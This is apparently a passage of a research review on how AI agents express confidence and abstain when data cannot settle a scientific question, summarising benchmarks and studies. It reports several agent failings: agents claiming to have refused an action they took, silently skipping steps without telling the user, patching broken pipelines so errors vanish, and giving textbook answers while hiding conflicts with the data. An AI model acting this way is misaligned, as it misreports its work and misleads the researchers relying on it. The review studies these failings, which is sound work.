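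Confidence is also harder to evaluate in long runs. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, recorded agents' stated confidence at several checkpoints in runs of up to 50 steps. This confidence did not consistently predict outcomes better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all checkpoints also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs, when an agent writes its conclusions.

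Direct tests of AI confidence on scientific tasks are few and small. *AgenticPosesRanker* (2026) describes an agent that ranks predictions of how a small molecule sits in a protein. The agent was right in two of four high-confidence cases, neither of the two medium-high-confidence cases, and three of four medium-confidence cases. With only ten cases, this shows only that the confidence labels aren't obviously useful. *VIALS* (2026) tested models, not agents, on interpreting images from the life sciences. Even when models rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5, their answers were right at most 30% of the time.

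Agents can also misread their own experiments. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of existing research runs. Two of the benchmarks, a contest to train a small language model faster and a set of chip-design tasks, recorded each experiment's real result, which could be compared with the agent's conclusion. When an agent called a result an improvement, it had beaten the run's previous best in 16% of cases in the training contest and 29% in chip design.

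In the training contest, the agents' verdicts contained some information, because only 1% of the results they called "no improvement" were in fact improvements. But running the same configuration twice changed the result by more than most of the agents' modifications did, so a lucky run looked like progress. In chip design, by contrast, results that agents called improvements were no more likely to be real improvements than results on which they gave no verdict.

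Agents also use such verdicts to choose their next experiment. In the training contest, 194 of 324 follow-up experiments built on an improvement that wasn't real. The study can't measure calibration because the agents didn't attach probabilities to these verdicts, but it does show that agents built later experiments on errors they hadn't noticed.

### Search tools and code execution

Confidence may also depend on which tools an agent uses. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a model answering from memory with versions that could use search for factual questions or a Python interpreter for mathematics problems. To keep the comparison fair, they measured average confidence only on questions that every version got wrong.

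Search raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers. On a set of ordinary factual questions, that confidence was 88% without search, 90% with search, and 95% after the researchers also trained the model to use search. Accuracy rose too, from 16% to 43%, so the trained agent was wrong less often but more confident when it was wrong. A code interpreter lowered confidence in wrong answers, from 97% to 92% on competition mathematics problems from 2024, and training lowered it further to 87%.

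Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. A search almost always returns something that looks relevant, even when it doesn't contain the answer, while an interpreter returns an error when the code fails. But the experiment can't fully separate the tool from the task, because the model used search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics. It also tested only one model, which has three billion parameters and is far smaller than those behind current research agents. A confidence of 87% in wrong answers is still very high.

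Running code may raise an agent's confidence more in scientific work than it did here, because code can run without an error and still produce a wrong curve. This happened often in Rawat and Flek's tests.

### Agreement across repeated runs

A scientist can avoid relying on an agent's stated confidence by running it several times and comparing the answers. Anthropic had its models attempt each BioMysteryBench question five times, and the results show why this could help. Claude Opus 4.6's wins were unreliable (right in only one or two attempts) 9% of the time on questions that experts could solve and 44% of the time on questions no expert solved. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share rose from 9% to 56%.

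The group that no expert solved has only 23 questions. The published percentages imply that Claude Opus 4.6 solved just nine of them at least once, so 44% is four questions. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, did this analysis, and Anthropic's researchers judged that it held up.

A scientist with a new question has no answer key, so they can't count correct attempts and can only check whether the runs agree. Disagreement is a strong warning. The astrophysics agent's estimates of a galaxy's halo mass differed by a factor of about 800, so a second run would probably have exposed the problem. Agreement is weaker evidence, because runs can share a mistake. For example, all the completed supernova runs made the same mistake in reporting an expansion rate.

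Agreement between different models can mislead in the same way. For 87% of tasks, Kaddour and colleagues' three models agreed before the coding attempt on whether it would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. After looking for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct.

Having an agent predict how much its answer would vary would take less computation than repeating the analysis. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) tested this by giving a supervising agent the code and conclusion from an analysis. The supervisor estimated how many of 100 repeats, each with slightly different but reasonable choices, would reach a more positive conclusion. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the results of real repeats when the data contained a signal, but only 0.18 when they did not, which is when a researcher most needs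 to know that a result is unstable.

Some agents do a version of this check within a single run. When Claude Opus 4.6 was unsure of an answer on BioMysteryBench, it often tried several methods and chose the answer they converged on. This is a sensible way to act on low confidence without abstaining, but the methods can share an error, just as separate runs can.

### When low confidence leads to abstention

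In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model withholds its answer when its confidence is low. They first had GPT-4o answer 1,000 factual questions, each with four options, and recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen answer, rescaled to improve calibration. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

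GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and did so more often when its earlier confidence had been low. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. A separate confidence rating, which the model gave in words, also helped predict abstention.

Confidence was linked to abstention but explained only a modest part of the variation in it. When GPT-4o had to answer all 1,000 questions, it got 637 right and 363 wrong. When it could abstain, it got 300 right and 134 wrong. Accuracy on the questions it answered therefore rose only from 64% to 69%, while the number of correct answers fell by more than half. The prompt encouraged abstention by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did.

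To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, a model whose internal activity they could change. They measured the difference between its activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference when the model was given new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they lowered its confidence by the largest amount they tried, and 7.0% of the time when they raised it.

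This is strong evidence that the direction they found controls abstention, but it is less clear that it represents only confidence. Kumaran and colleagues defined high confidence as a large gap between the model's best answer and the option to abstain, so the definition included any preference for or against abstaining. They attribute about two thirds of the effect to a shift in confidence between answering and abstaining, and about a quarter to a change in how the model acts on a given level of confidence.

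In a last experiment, the prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, such as 70%. Abstention rose with the threshold, and confidence still affected whether the model abstained at every threshold. Getting this behaviour could require careful wording, however. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the most effective one. They also left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions when given the option.

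### When a higher penalty changes almost nothing

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found much less flexibility. Their prompts offered one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty for a wrong answer that ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only if the model is at least about 99% sure. Across several models and three sets of questions, the penalty barely changed how often the models abstained or how confident they said they were. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made no real difference.

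The researchers then applied the decision rule themselves, discarding an answer whenever the model's stated confidence was too low for the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But even with the rule, all ten models scored below zero, the score for always abstaining. Their stated confidence was useful enough to avoid many losses, but they still gave too many wrong answers with near-certainty.

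These results are consistent with those of Kumaran and colleagues. A model could abstain whenever its confidence falls below 77%, whatever the penalty. Its abstention would then depend on its confidence, as in Kumaran and colleagues' study, and would stay the same when the penalty changed, as in Wang and colleagues' study. The experiment with stated thresholds also fits this explanation, because the prompt supplied the cut-off. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the models had to work out the cut-off from the penalty, and they either failed to do so or did not use the result.

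Differences between models probably aren't the main reason, since both studies included versions of DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next. But the formats differed, and only the first study's prompt openly encouraged caution. Neither study ran the direct test, which would give the same models the same questions, once with a penalty and once with the equivalent threshold. When using a scientific agent, it seems safer to state the required confidence than to describe how serious a mistake would be, and safer still to apply the threshold outside the agent.

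An outside cut-off works only if the agent's stated confidence stays informative, and incentives can make it less so. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), an agent answered multiple-choice mathematics questions within a game about delegating work to AI. It overstated its accuracy by about 10 percentage points when asked directly and by 19 points inside the game, where the difference in confidence between its right and wrong answers was also half as large. A penalty for errors did not lower models' stated confidence, but the incentives in this game raised the agent's.

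### How the decision forms inside a model

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why a model may answer even when it has registered that it can't. The study examined ten smaller models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the questions it used had no answer, for example because the text they referred to did not contain the necessary fact.

Just before a model writes its first word, it has a score for every word it might use. The researchers took the highest score among words that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among words that begin an abstention, such as the start of "I don't know". The sign of this difference matched whether the model then answered or abstained in almost 98% of cases. The difference also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the answer score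 was still higher on 27% of the unanswerable ones.

A model processes its input through a sequence of layers, and each part of a layer pushes it towards answering or abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues switched parts on and off to find those that affected this choice, typically about 5% of the total. Parts that favoured answering were more common in the earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining tended to act near the end. When a model answered an unanswerable question, the late push towards abstaining was too weak to overcome the earlier push towards answering.

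Strengthening that late push doesn't solve the problem. Amplifying it moderately reduced wrongly given answers from 30% to 20% of unanswerable questions, but raised needless abstentions from 32% to 42% of answerable ones. Before amplification, the models abstained too much about as often as they abstained too little. A small classifier that read the pushes separately made better decisions than the model itself, by about 12 percentage points, and cut needless abstentions to 13%. The model therefore contained useful information that it lost when it added the pushes together.

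The study covers only questions that have no answer. It might help explain why an agent reports a parameter that its data can't determine, but it does little to explain why an agent names the wrong gene when the right one is in the data.

### Invented evidence

The information an agent is given can also change whether it answers without changing its confidence much. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models whether a share's price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. Each model could give a probability, call a search tool, or decline on the grounds that the outcome is unpredictable. The models gave a probability in 6.5% of cases when shown only the question, and in 54.0% when also shown a professional-looking panel of market indicators. The average distance of their probabilities from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7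 percentage points.

In a second experiment, Aggarwal replaced the figures on the panel with values from other dates. Models committed to a probability in 37.6% of cases with a genuine full panel, 36.8% with a full panel on which everything but the asset's name was false, and 24.5% with a shorter panel. How often they committed seemed to depend more on the amount of data shown than on whether the data were true.

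Commitment is a broad measure here, because it counts even a forecast of 52%, which is hardly a confident error. If only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% count, the figure with the full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%. The forecasts were still worse than a constant forecast of 50%, with a Brier score of 0.281 compared with 0.25.

In the second experiment, the effect came almost entirely from three Claude models. Four other models never committed, and three nearly always did. The study has a single author and mostly concerns market forecasts, with some tests on sports and weather. Nobody has yet run the same experiment with scientific data, where an agent has usually produced many plots and tables of its own by the time it has to decide.

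Most of the effect disappeared when the prompt told the models to classify the question as knowable or not before acting, and commitment with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. A similarly long instruction to be thorough lowered it only to 47.6%. Models told to classify first still answered questions that the panel settled, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value, and they were almost always right.

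Wang and colleagues' instruction to use confidence had no such success, possibly because the questions were of a different kind. A model can tell from the wording alone that a ten-day share forecast is unpredictable. To abstain on a hard exam question, it has to recognise that its own answer is probably wrong, which it can't tell from the question. A scientific agent has to do both, and asking it first whether the data could answer the question is likely to help mainly with the first task, which is easier.

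## Tests in which the right response is to say the data cannot decide

To test whether an agent recognises when its data can't answer a question, evaluators need tasks where they know the data is insufficient. But a test made up only of such tasks would give full marks to an agent that always abstains. Evaluators therefore pair a solvable task with a near-copy in which they have removed or corrupted the evidence, and credit the agent only if it responds correctly to both. An agent that always answers or always abstains fails every pair. An agent that ignores the task and chooses at random whether to answer, doing so with probability p, passes a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

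Some tests add a version in which the evidence supports a different answer. This catches agents that give a remembered answer without using the data.

### One question, several versions of the data

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) built a test of this kind from BAISBench, a set of multiple-choice questions based on published single-cell studies, which measure gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they chose in advance a statistic that would settle it, such as a gene's average activity in each type of cell. Only 22 of the 193 questions could be settled this way, and for four of those the data did not support the benchmark's answer key, which left 18 questions.

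They then made three edited versions of the data files. In the intact version, they only shuffled the order of the cells and genes and changed some identifiers, so the evidence stayed the same. In the withdrawn version, they removed the evidence for the answer, for example by deleting a gene or a comparison group. In the flipped version, they made the data support another option, for example by swapping the values of two genes. They recomputed the statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had worked. They also removed clues to the edits, because during development one agent discovered a swap from a file name left in a compressed file's header.

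Three Claude models and two GPT-5.6 models attempted each version three times, and Biomni, a biomedical agent running on Claude Sonnet 5, attempted each once. None had web access. Each agent submitted an answer, a confidence level, a judgement of how well the data supported the answer, and a short statement of evidence. The questions had no "cannot tell" option, so an agent could abstain only through its judgement of the data.

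Reading the trajectory of a single run can't replace this comparison. Two agents could take identical steps on the original data and give the same answer, even if only one would have changed its answer had the data been different.

### The missing PECAM1 gene

One question is which of four genes (PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 or PAX7) marks endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The correct answer is PECAM1, and the original data support it. For the withdrawn version, Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the files. For the flipped version, they swapped the PECAM1 and PAX7 values in every cell, so that PAX7 appeared to be the marker.

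All 16 runs chose PECAM1, both on the original data and when the gene was missing. Claude Opus 5.5 noted that PECAM1 was not in the gene list and picked it as "the only option left". The three Claude Haiku 4.5 runs stated that the data could not settle the question, and the other 13 reported partial support. On the flipped data, five runs switched to PAX7, three from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two from GPT-5.6 Terra.

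"Partial support" is a defensible description here. With PECAM1 missing, the data still show that the other three genes are poor markers of endothelial cells, so if exactly one option is right, it must be PECAM1. But this reasoning depends on the list of options. A scientist with an open question has no such list and could not infer PECAM1 from the same data.

### Evidence-grounded accuracy

Zhang and Li combine the three responses into one measure, evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA):

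$$\text{EGA} = \Pr\bigl[\,a(E) = c \;\wedge\; \bigl(a(E_w) \neq a(E) \,\vee\, \text{flag}(E_w)\bigr) \;\wedge\; a(E_f) = c'\,\bigr]$$

Here a is the agent's answer, c is the correct answer, and c′ is the option that the flipped data support. E, E_w and E_f are the original, withdrawn and flipped data. "Flag" means that the agent says the data do not support an answer. A correct answer counts only if the agent also changes its answer or flags the problem when given the withdrawn data, and chooses c′ when given the flipped data. On the PECAM1 question, all 16 runs answered correctly, but only the three Claude Haiku 4.5 runs also met the other conditions, so accuracy was 100% and evidence-grounded accuracy was 19% (3/16).

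The table gives the results for all 18 questions, in per cent.

| Agent | Accuracy | Accuracy without any data | Flagged withdrawn data | Followed flipped data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 41 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 31 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 31 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 81 | 31 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94 | 80 | 37 | 63 | 35 |
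| Biomni (Claude Sonnet 5) | 100 | not tested | 28 | 67 | 39 |

The three Claude Code agents (the first three rows) averaged 95% accuracy but only 41% evidence-grounded accuracy. They got 83% right when they received only the question and some background, so the data raised accuracy by only 12 percentage points. Random variation between runs doesn't explain the gap between accuracy and evidence-grounded accuracy, because the agents gave the same answer to the original and intact versions 98% of the time, the same rate as when they repeated a run.

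Claude Haiku 4.5, the least accurate agent, had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead comes from changing its answer on withdrawn data without flagging a problem, which the formula accepts. Under a stricter version that requires a flag, all the agents score between 17% and 28%. With only 18 questions, the ranking of the agents is uncertain, but all of them lost more than a third of their accuracy under the looser measure.

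### What the agents noticed

On withdrawn data, the Claude agents said that the data could not decide in only 35% of runs, and in 84% of those runs they gave the answer in the key anyway. They still received 77% of the benchmark's credit.

These figures understate how aware the agents were of the problem. The format forced them to choose an option, so an agent that flagged the data and then picked the most likely option did about as well as the format allowed. Many others expressed some doubt. Agents claimed full support for their answer in only 16% of runs on withdrawn data, and their average confidence fell from 90 to 69. Most of these runs were therefore not confident errors, at least for a reader who saw the agent's comments as well as its answer, but a benchmark that records only the chosen option would miss those comments.

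Zhang and Li then repeated the test with an extra option, that the data were insufficient. The Claude agents never chose it on the original data, where their accuracy was 97%, so offering it caused no over-abstention. On withdrawn data, they chose it in 57% of runs, and credit for the old answer fell from 77% to 31%. For example, after the deletion of the gene TMPRSS2 in the first test, which had no such option, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the answer in the key but described it as a low-confidence extrapolation. It abstained once the option was available.

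The "insufficient data" option had much less effect on flipped data, where agents chose it in 6% of runs and credit for the old answer fell only from 30% to 21%. Flipped data support an answer, though not the expected one, so abstaining is the wrong response. An agent that holds on to the expected answer needs a way to report a conflict with the data, which "insufficient data" doesn't describe.

Language models that grade other agents' work had the same weakness as the benchmark's score. Zhang and Li gave a Claude judge the key and a condensed trajectory for each run. On flipped data, the judge scored a run that followed the data above one that kept the old answer only about 12% of the time. When the researchers told the judge that matching the key was not enough and the agent's own analysis had to support the answer, the rate rose to 83%. The same instruction raised a GPT judge's rate from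 10% to 73%.

### Hiding the gene names

An agent might stick to the old answer because it can't analyse the data well or because it thinks it already knows the answer. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li took ten questions about genes and replaced every gene name with a meaningless code, in both the data and the question. The measurements stayed the same, but the agent could no longer use what it remembered about PECAM1 or any other gene.

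When the names were removed, the Claude agents' accuracy on these questions without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing. Their accuracy with data barely changed, going from 94% to 91%. The agents could therefore do the analysis. On flipped data, the share of runs that followed the evidence rose from 58% to 93%, and evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. Both GPT models improved in the same way.

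This is good evidence that prior knowledge competed with the data, although the codes also removed other cues the names provide. However, across the full set of questions, agents followed flipped data about equally often whether they had answered correctly without data (62%) or not (57%). If prior knowledge were the only cause, they should have followed it less often where they already knew the answer.

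Hiding the names helped less when the data had been withdrawn. In those tests, credit for the old answer fell from 79% to 52%. Agents checked the three genes they could find, saw that none fitted, and chose the missing one by elimination.

Zhang and Li also used four genetics problems with synthetic data, where memory offers little help. The Claude agents' answers tracked the reversals about as closely as their run-to-run variation allowed, though few were accurate enough to pass. But in two of the problems, Zhang and Li removed the signal by shuffling which genetic or trait measurements belonged to which individual or line. None of the agents flagged this, and they instead fitted a model and reported little or no effect. The mistake is understandable because such data look much like data from a gene that really has no effect, but a scientist who reads "no effect" may abandon a gene that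 matters.

### When known biology should outweigh the data

A good scientist doesn't accept every surprising measurement. Suppose one data file in 1,000 has swapped gene labels, while a textbook marker fails in only one tissue in 100,000. If a file shows the marker in the wrong cells, swapped labels are about 100 times as likely as a real failure of the marker, so an agent that keeps the textbook answer is reasoning correctly.

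Zhang and Li moved the values of RHO, a gene characteristic of the eye's rod cells, to the cone cells. Claude Sonnet 5 found that RHO was now far higher in cones, concluded that the column looked wrongly annotated, and answered "rods" on the basis of known biology. It was right to suspect the column, and it disclosed what it had done. Evidence-grounded accuracy still counts this run as a failure, because on flipped data the metric accepts only the answer that the altered values support.

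The wording of some questions also makes the expected answer hard to call wrong. The tendon question asks which marker "was used" to identify the cells, and the original study did use PECAM1, regardless of what the edited file shows.

Zhang and Li reply that in most runs that kept the old answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict. In other flipped versions, the change was biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types. An agent has little reason to distrust such data, yet agents followed them only slightly more often, in 67% of runs compared with 61% overall. The experiment with hidden names shows that prior knowledge influenced the answers, but not that the agents were wrong to use it, because a careful scientist who couldn't see the names would also follow the data more often.

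The stronger complaint is that in many runs the agent never mentioned a conflict between the data and the textbook. A researcher who studies a diseased tissue often wants to know whether it differs from the textbook description, and an agent that gives the textbook answer without mentioning the conflict can hide the discovery. If the agent gives that answer but says that the data contradict it, the researcher can check the labels or repeat the measurement. A fairer version of the test would give credit for this response as well as for following the flipped data. This change would raise the published scores of runs like the one on RHO, but not those of the many runs that never mentioned a conflict.

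### Stopping partway through a task

An agent often can't tell from the request alone that it should stop, and discovers the problem only after several steps. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. Most are everyday jobs such as booking travel or managing files, but about half ask for a report, a check or an analysis, as a researcher might. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail. In one pair, the agent has to confirm that a document is the approved 2024 version and then summarise it. In the task where it should abstain, the file's own record gives the year as 2024 but the official registry gives 2025.

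The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Models acted correctly on 81% of the tasks they should have carried out but abstained correctly on only 59% of those where they should have abstained. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at completing tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining than at acting.

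Conflicting evidence, as in the case of the two dates, was the hardest of the eight kinds of problem, with both tasks correct in only 28% of pairs. The easiest was a missing tool, at 67%. This is worrying for scientific work, where sources and measurements often disagree. A missing tool is hard to overlook because the agent can't take the next step without it, but when evidence conflicts, the agent can pick one of the values and continue.

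In tasks where the problem emerged only during the run, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received the tool result that revealed it, so failing to look was not the main cause. This resembles Zhang and Li's runs on withdrawn data and the ignored evidence in the Corral study.

In about 20% of the runs in which the agent should have abstained, it delivered a result anyway. In another 18%, it did not take the critical action but never told the user. In 3%, it took the action and then claimed to have refused, which is the most misleading of the three failures.

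Liu and colleagues used language models to write the tasks. Three human annotators each judged at least 94% of a sample of 100 pairs to be well designed. Each model attempted each task only once. The models date from May 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

### Repairing data that cannot be repaired

Bioinformatics agents face a version of this problem when a data file is damaged. An agent that gets an error message usually tries to fix the cause and rerun the step. That works for a mistyped command, but the agent cannot restore sequencing reads that are missing from the file.

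Kurjan and Cribbs (2026) test this in *FlowBench*, which scores 23 models separately on planning an analysis, recovering from faults and interpreting results. They gave the models pipelines with faults such as a truncated or empty sequencing file. If the fault couldn't be fixed, the only safe response was to stop and report it. Models often proposed changes that let the pipeline finish without an error even though the data were still invalid. Like CMBAgent's wrong curves, these unsafe repairs are harder to notice than a crash because they remove the error message that would have warned the scientist.

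Cribbs gives the figures in a blog post, *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?* Claude Opus 4.7 correctly refused 75% of the time and never made an unsafe repair. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made unsafe repairs 50% of the time, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 42% of the time. These percentages are consistent with twelve attempts per model, such as four faults tried three times each. If the sample was that small, 50% and 42% differ by a single attempt, and only the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the other models is large enough to take seriously.

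When the same models only had to interpret the outputs of a finished analysis, all of them declined to answer a question that those outputs couldn't answer. Cribbs concludes that declining to answer a question and halting a pipeline are separate skills. An error message may lead to the wrong response because it looks like a problem to solve, and a repair that runs looks like success.

This perfect record seems to conflict with Zhang and Li's results, where agents often answered questions that their data couldn't settle. But Zhang and Li's agents could usually answer from memory, and the questions initially gave them no way to decline. An agent's abstaining on one kind of unanswerable question is therefore weak evidence that it will abstain on another.

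Harmful repairs are clearest when files are damaged, but they can also happen when the data are valid. *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics*, a review, distinguishes repairs to the software, such as correcting a file path or installing a missing program, from changes to the science. If an agent gets a failed step to run by loosening a quality threshold, switching to another reference genome or comparing different groups, it has changed the question the analysis answers, and the scientist needs to know about the change.

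*BioAgent Bench* (2026) found that leading agents completed standard bioinformatics pipelines at high rates but validated their input files poorly and chose between files for superficial reasons. Cribbs recommends running file-integrity checks outside the language model so that the agent can't approve its own repairs.

### Whether reasoning training makes abstention worse

Most current agents run on reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that this training makes models worse at noticing that information is missing. The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't stated. Some questions come from standard science and mathematics tests,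 with the necessary background removed.

The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average, including in mathematics and science. When one of the models, s1.1, was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort.

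The models' written reasoning often expressed doubt, but their final answers were still definite. The likely cause is that reasoning models learn largely from problems with a checkable right answer, where abstaining earns no reward. Kirichenko and colleagues present this only as a hypothesis, but results from a separate series of models support it. The developers of that series had released a version from each stage of training, and abstention fell at the stage that rewarded correct answers.

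Two pairs of models from early 2025 are a narrow basis for a general claim, but later work on open models supports it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning versions again did worse at abstaining, even though the prompt warned them that information might be missing. They typically identified what was missing within the first quarter of their reasoning and then kept going. However, the main statistical comparison uses the gap between how well a model answers and how well it abstains, which also widens when a model gets better at answering without getting worse at abstaining.

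All the reasoning models also abstained less accurately than people did. But the 83 participants saw examples beforehand and had to choose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable", which is easier than raising the problem unprompted in a free-form answer.

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, report that even after a model recognizes that information is missing, it often invents a convenient assumption and answers on that basis. In a research report, that assumption might be a sample size or a unit that the data never specified.

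The evidence is mixed for the larger commercial models. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on instructions for robots, some of which were ambiguous or referred to an object that wasn't there. GPT-5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning effort. In *FlowBench*, too, reasoning models were among the least reliable at recognising faults that couldn't be repaired.

By contrast, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reports a large improvement on a withdrawn-evidence test. OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, and still asked the questions. Its older reasoning model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 with reasoning. The drop is too large to dismiss, although OpenAI chose and ran the test itself and a missing image is easier to notice than a flaw in a dataset.

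In Liu and colleagues' study, Claude models improved at abstaining by 13 percentage points across successive versions, and Gemini models by 22. The GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at abstaining. Abstention therefore often declines with reasoning training, but not always, and a developer's newest model may not abstain better than the one it replaces.

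## How researchers come to rely on a wrong result

When an agent answers a question it should have declined, the scientist who reads the report can still catch the mistake, but they need a reason to doubt the result, time to check it, and access to the part of the run where the error is visible. Experiments and surveys have measured these conditions separately, so the links between them are mostly inferred. The studies also often had few participants, or participants who weren't scientists.

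### Judging a result by how it reads

Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude to summarise a paper he had written and reading in the summary that poetry improves memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poems that two community groups wrote about environmental change, and it did not look at memory. He caught the mistake only because the paper was his. The summary was well written, and a figure as precise as 27% gives the impression that it was measured.

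An agent's report may contain links that work and code that reruns without errors. Neither shows that the result is right, since a real source may not support the sentence that cites it, and a faulty script gives the same wrong output each time.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge whether a model's answer is right from the model's explanation. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from its internal probabilities, then had it explain its answer. In the first experiment, 122 people read these explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's confidence.

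The models' own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. The participants' estimates had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations did not convey it.

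The participants were members of the US public, most of them without expertise in the subjects, and the models are old. A scientist reading about their own field would probably do better, since they can recognise an implausible value. But a scientist who asks an agent for an analysis they could not do themselves is in much the same position as these participants.

### What an expression of doubt changes

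In a second experiment, with 179 other people, Steyvers and colleagues varied whether the model began by saying it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer, and whether it then gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants trusted answers less at each lower level of stated certainty. They also trusted answers more when the explanation was longer, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). The long explanations were typically about 60 to 120 words, far shorter than an agent's report.

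In this experiment, the stated certainty was unrelated to the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. In this subset, people's trust was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Knowing that an answer was doubtful did not tell them which answer was correct. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

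A scientist can respond to doubt by, for example, opening the data or repeating the analysis, which these participants could not do. The experiment shows that expressed doubt lowers trust, but it is an inference that lower trust leads a scientist to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites a related finding that people were less likely to rely on wrong answers containing phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depended on the phrasing.

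Steyvers and colleagues did not test outright abstention, which should have a stronger effect than a hedge because it leaves the reader no answer to accept. A scientist who learns that the reads are too shallow to identify a gene has to sequence more deeply, try another method or drop the question. If the report instead names a gene and adds a caveat, the scientist can use the gene and forget the caveat.

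### How much scientists check

Scientists have limited time to check AI output. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 89% of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking AI output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. The other 54% spent a quarter or less, which for someone who saves seven hours is at most an hour and three quarters a week to check everything they used AI for.

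These figures don't show which results the scientists checked or how many errors they found. The sample may also overrepresent frequent users of AI, because the researchers recruited through online panels.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied what scientists do rather than what they report doing, using more than half a million messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT. On average, the academics followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, a check or a revision. They did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. They may also have checked answers to the remaining requests, because a scientist can compare an answer with the data without telling ChatGPT.

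The researchers also surveyed 251 of these scientists, and about 45% said that time spent checking or correcting answers limited the value of AI (Xu, 2026, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a Chinese news report on the study). All the participants had signed up for a research version of ChatGPT, so they were probably more interested in AI than most scientists.

Scientists don't have time to check every result an AI agent gives them, so they have to choose which ones to check. The agent helps them choose when it says it is unsure, but if it states a wrong result confidently, that result looks just like the ones that don't need checking.

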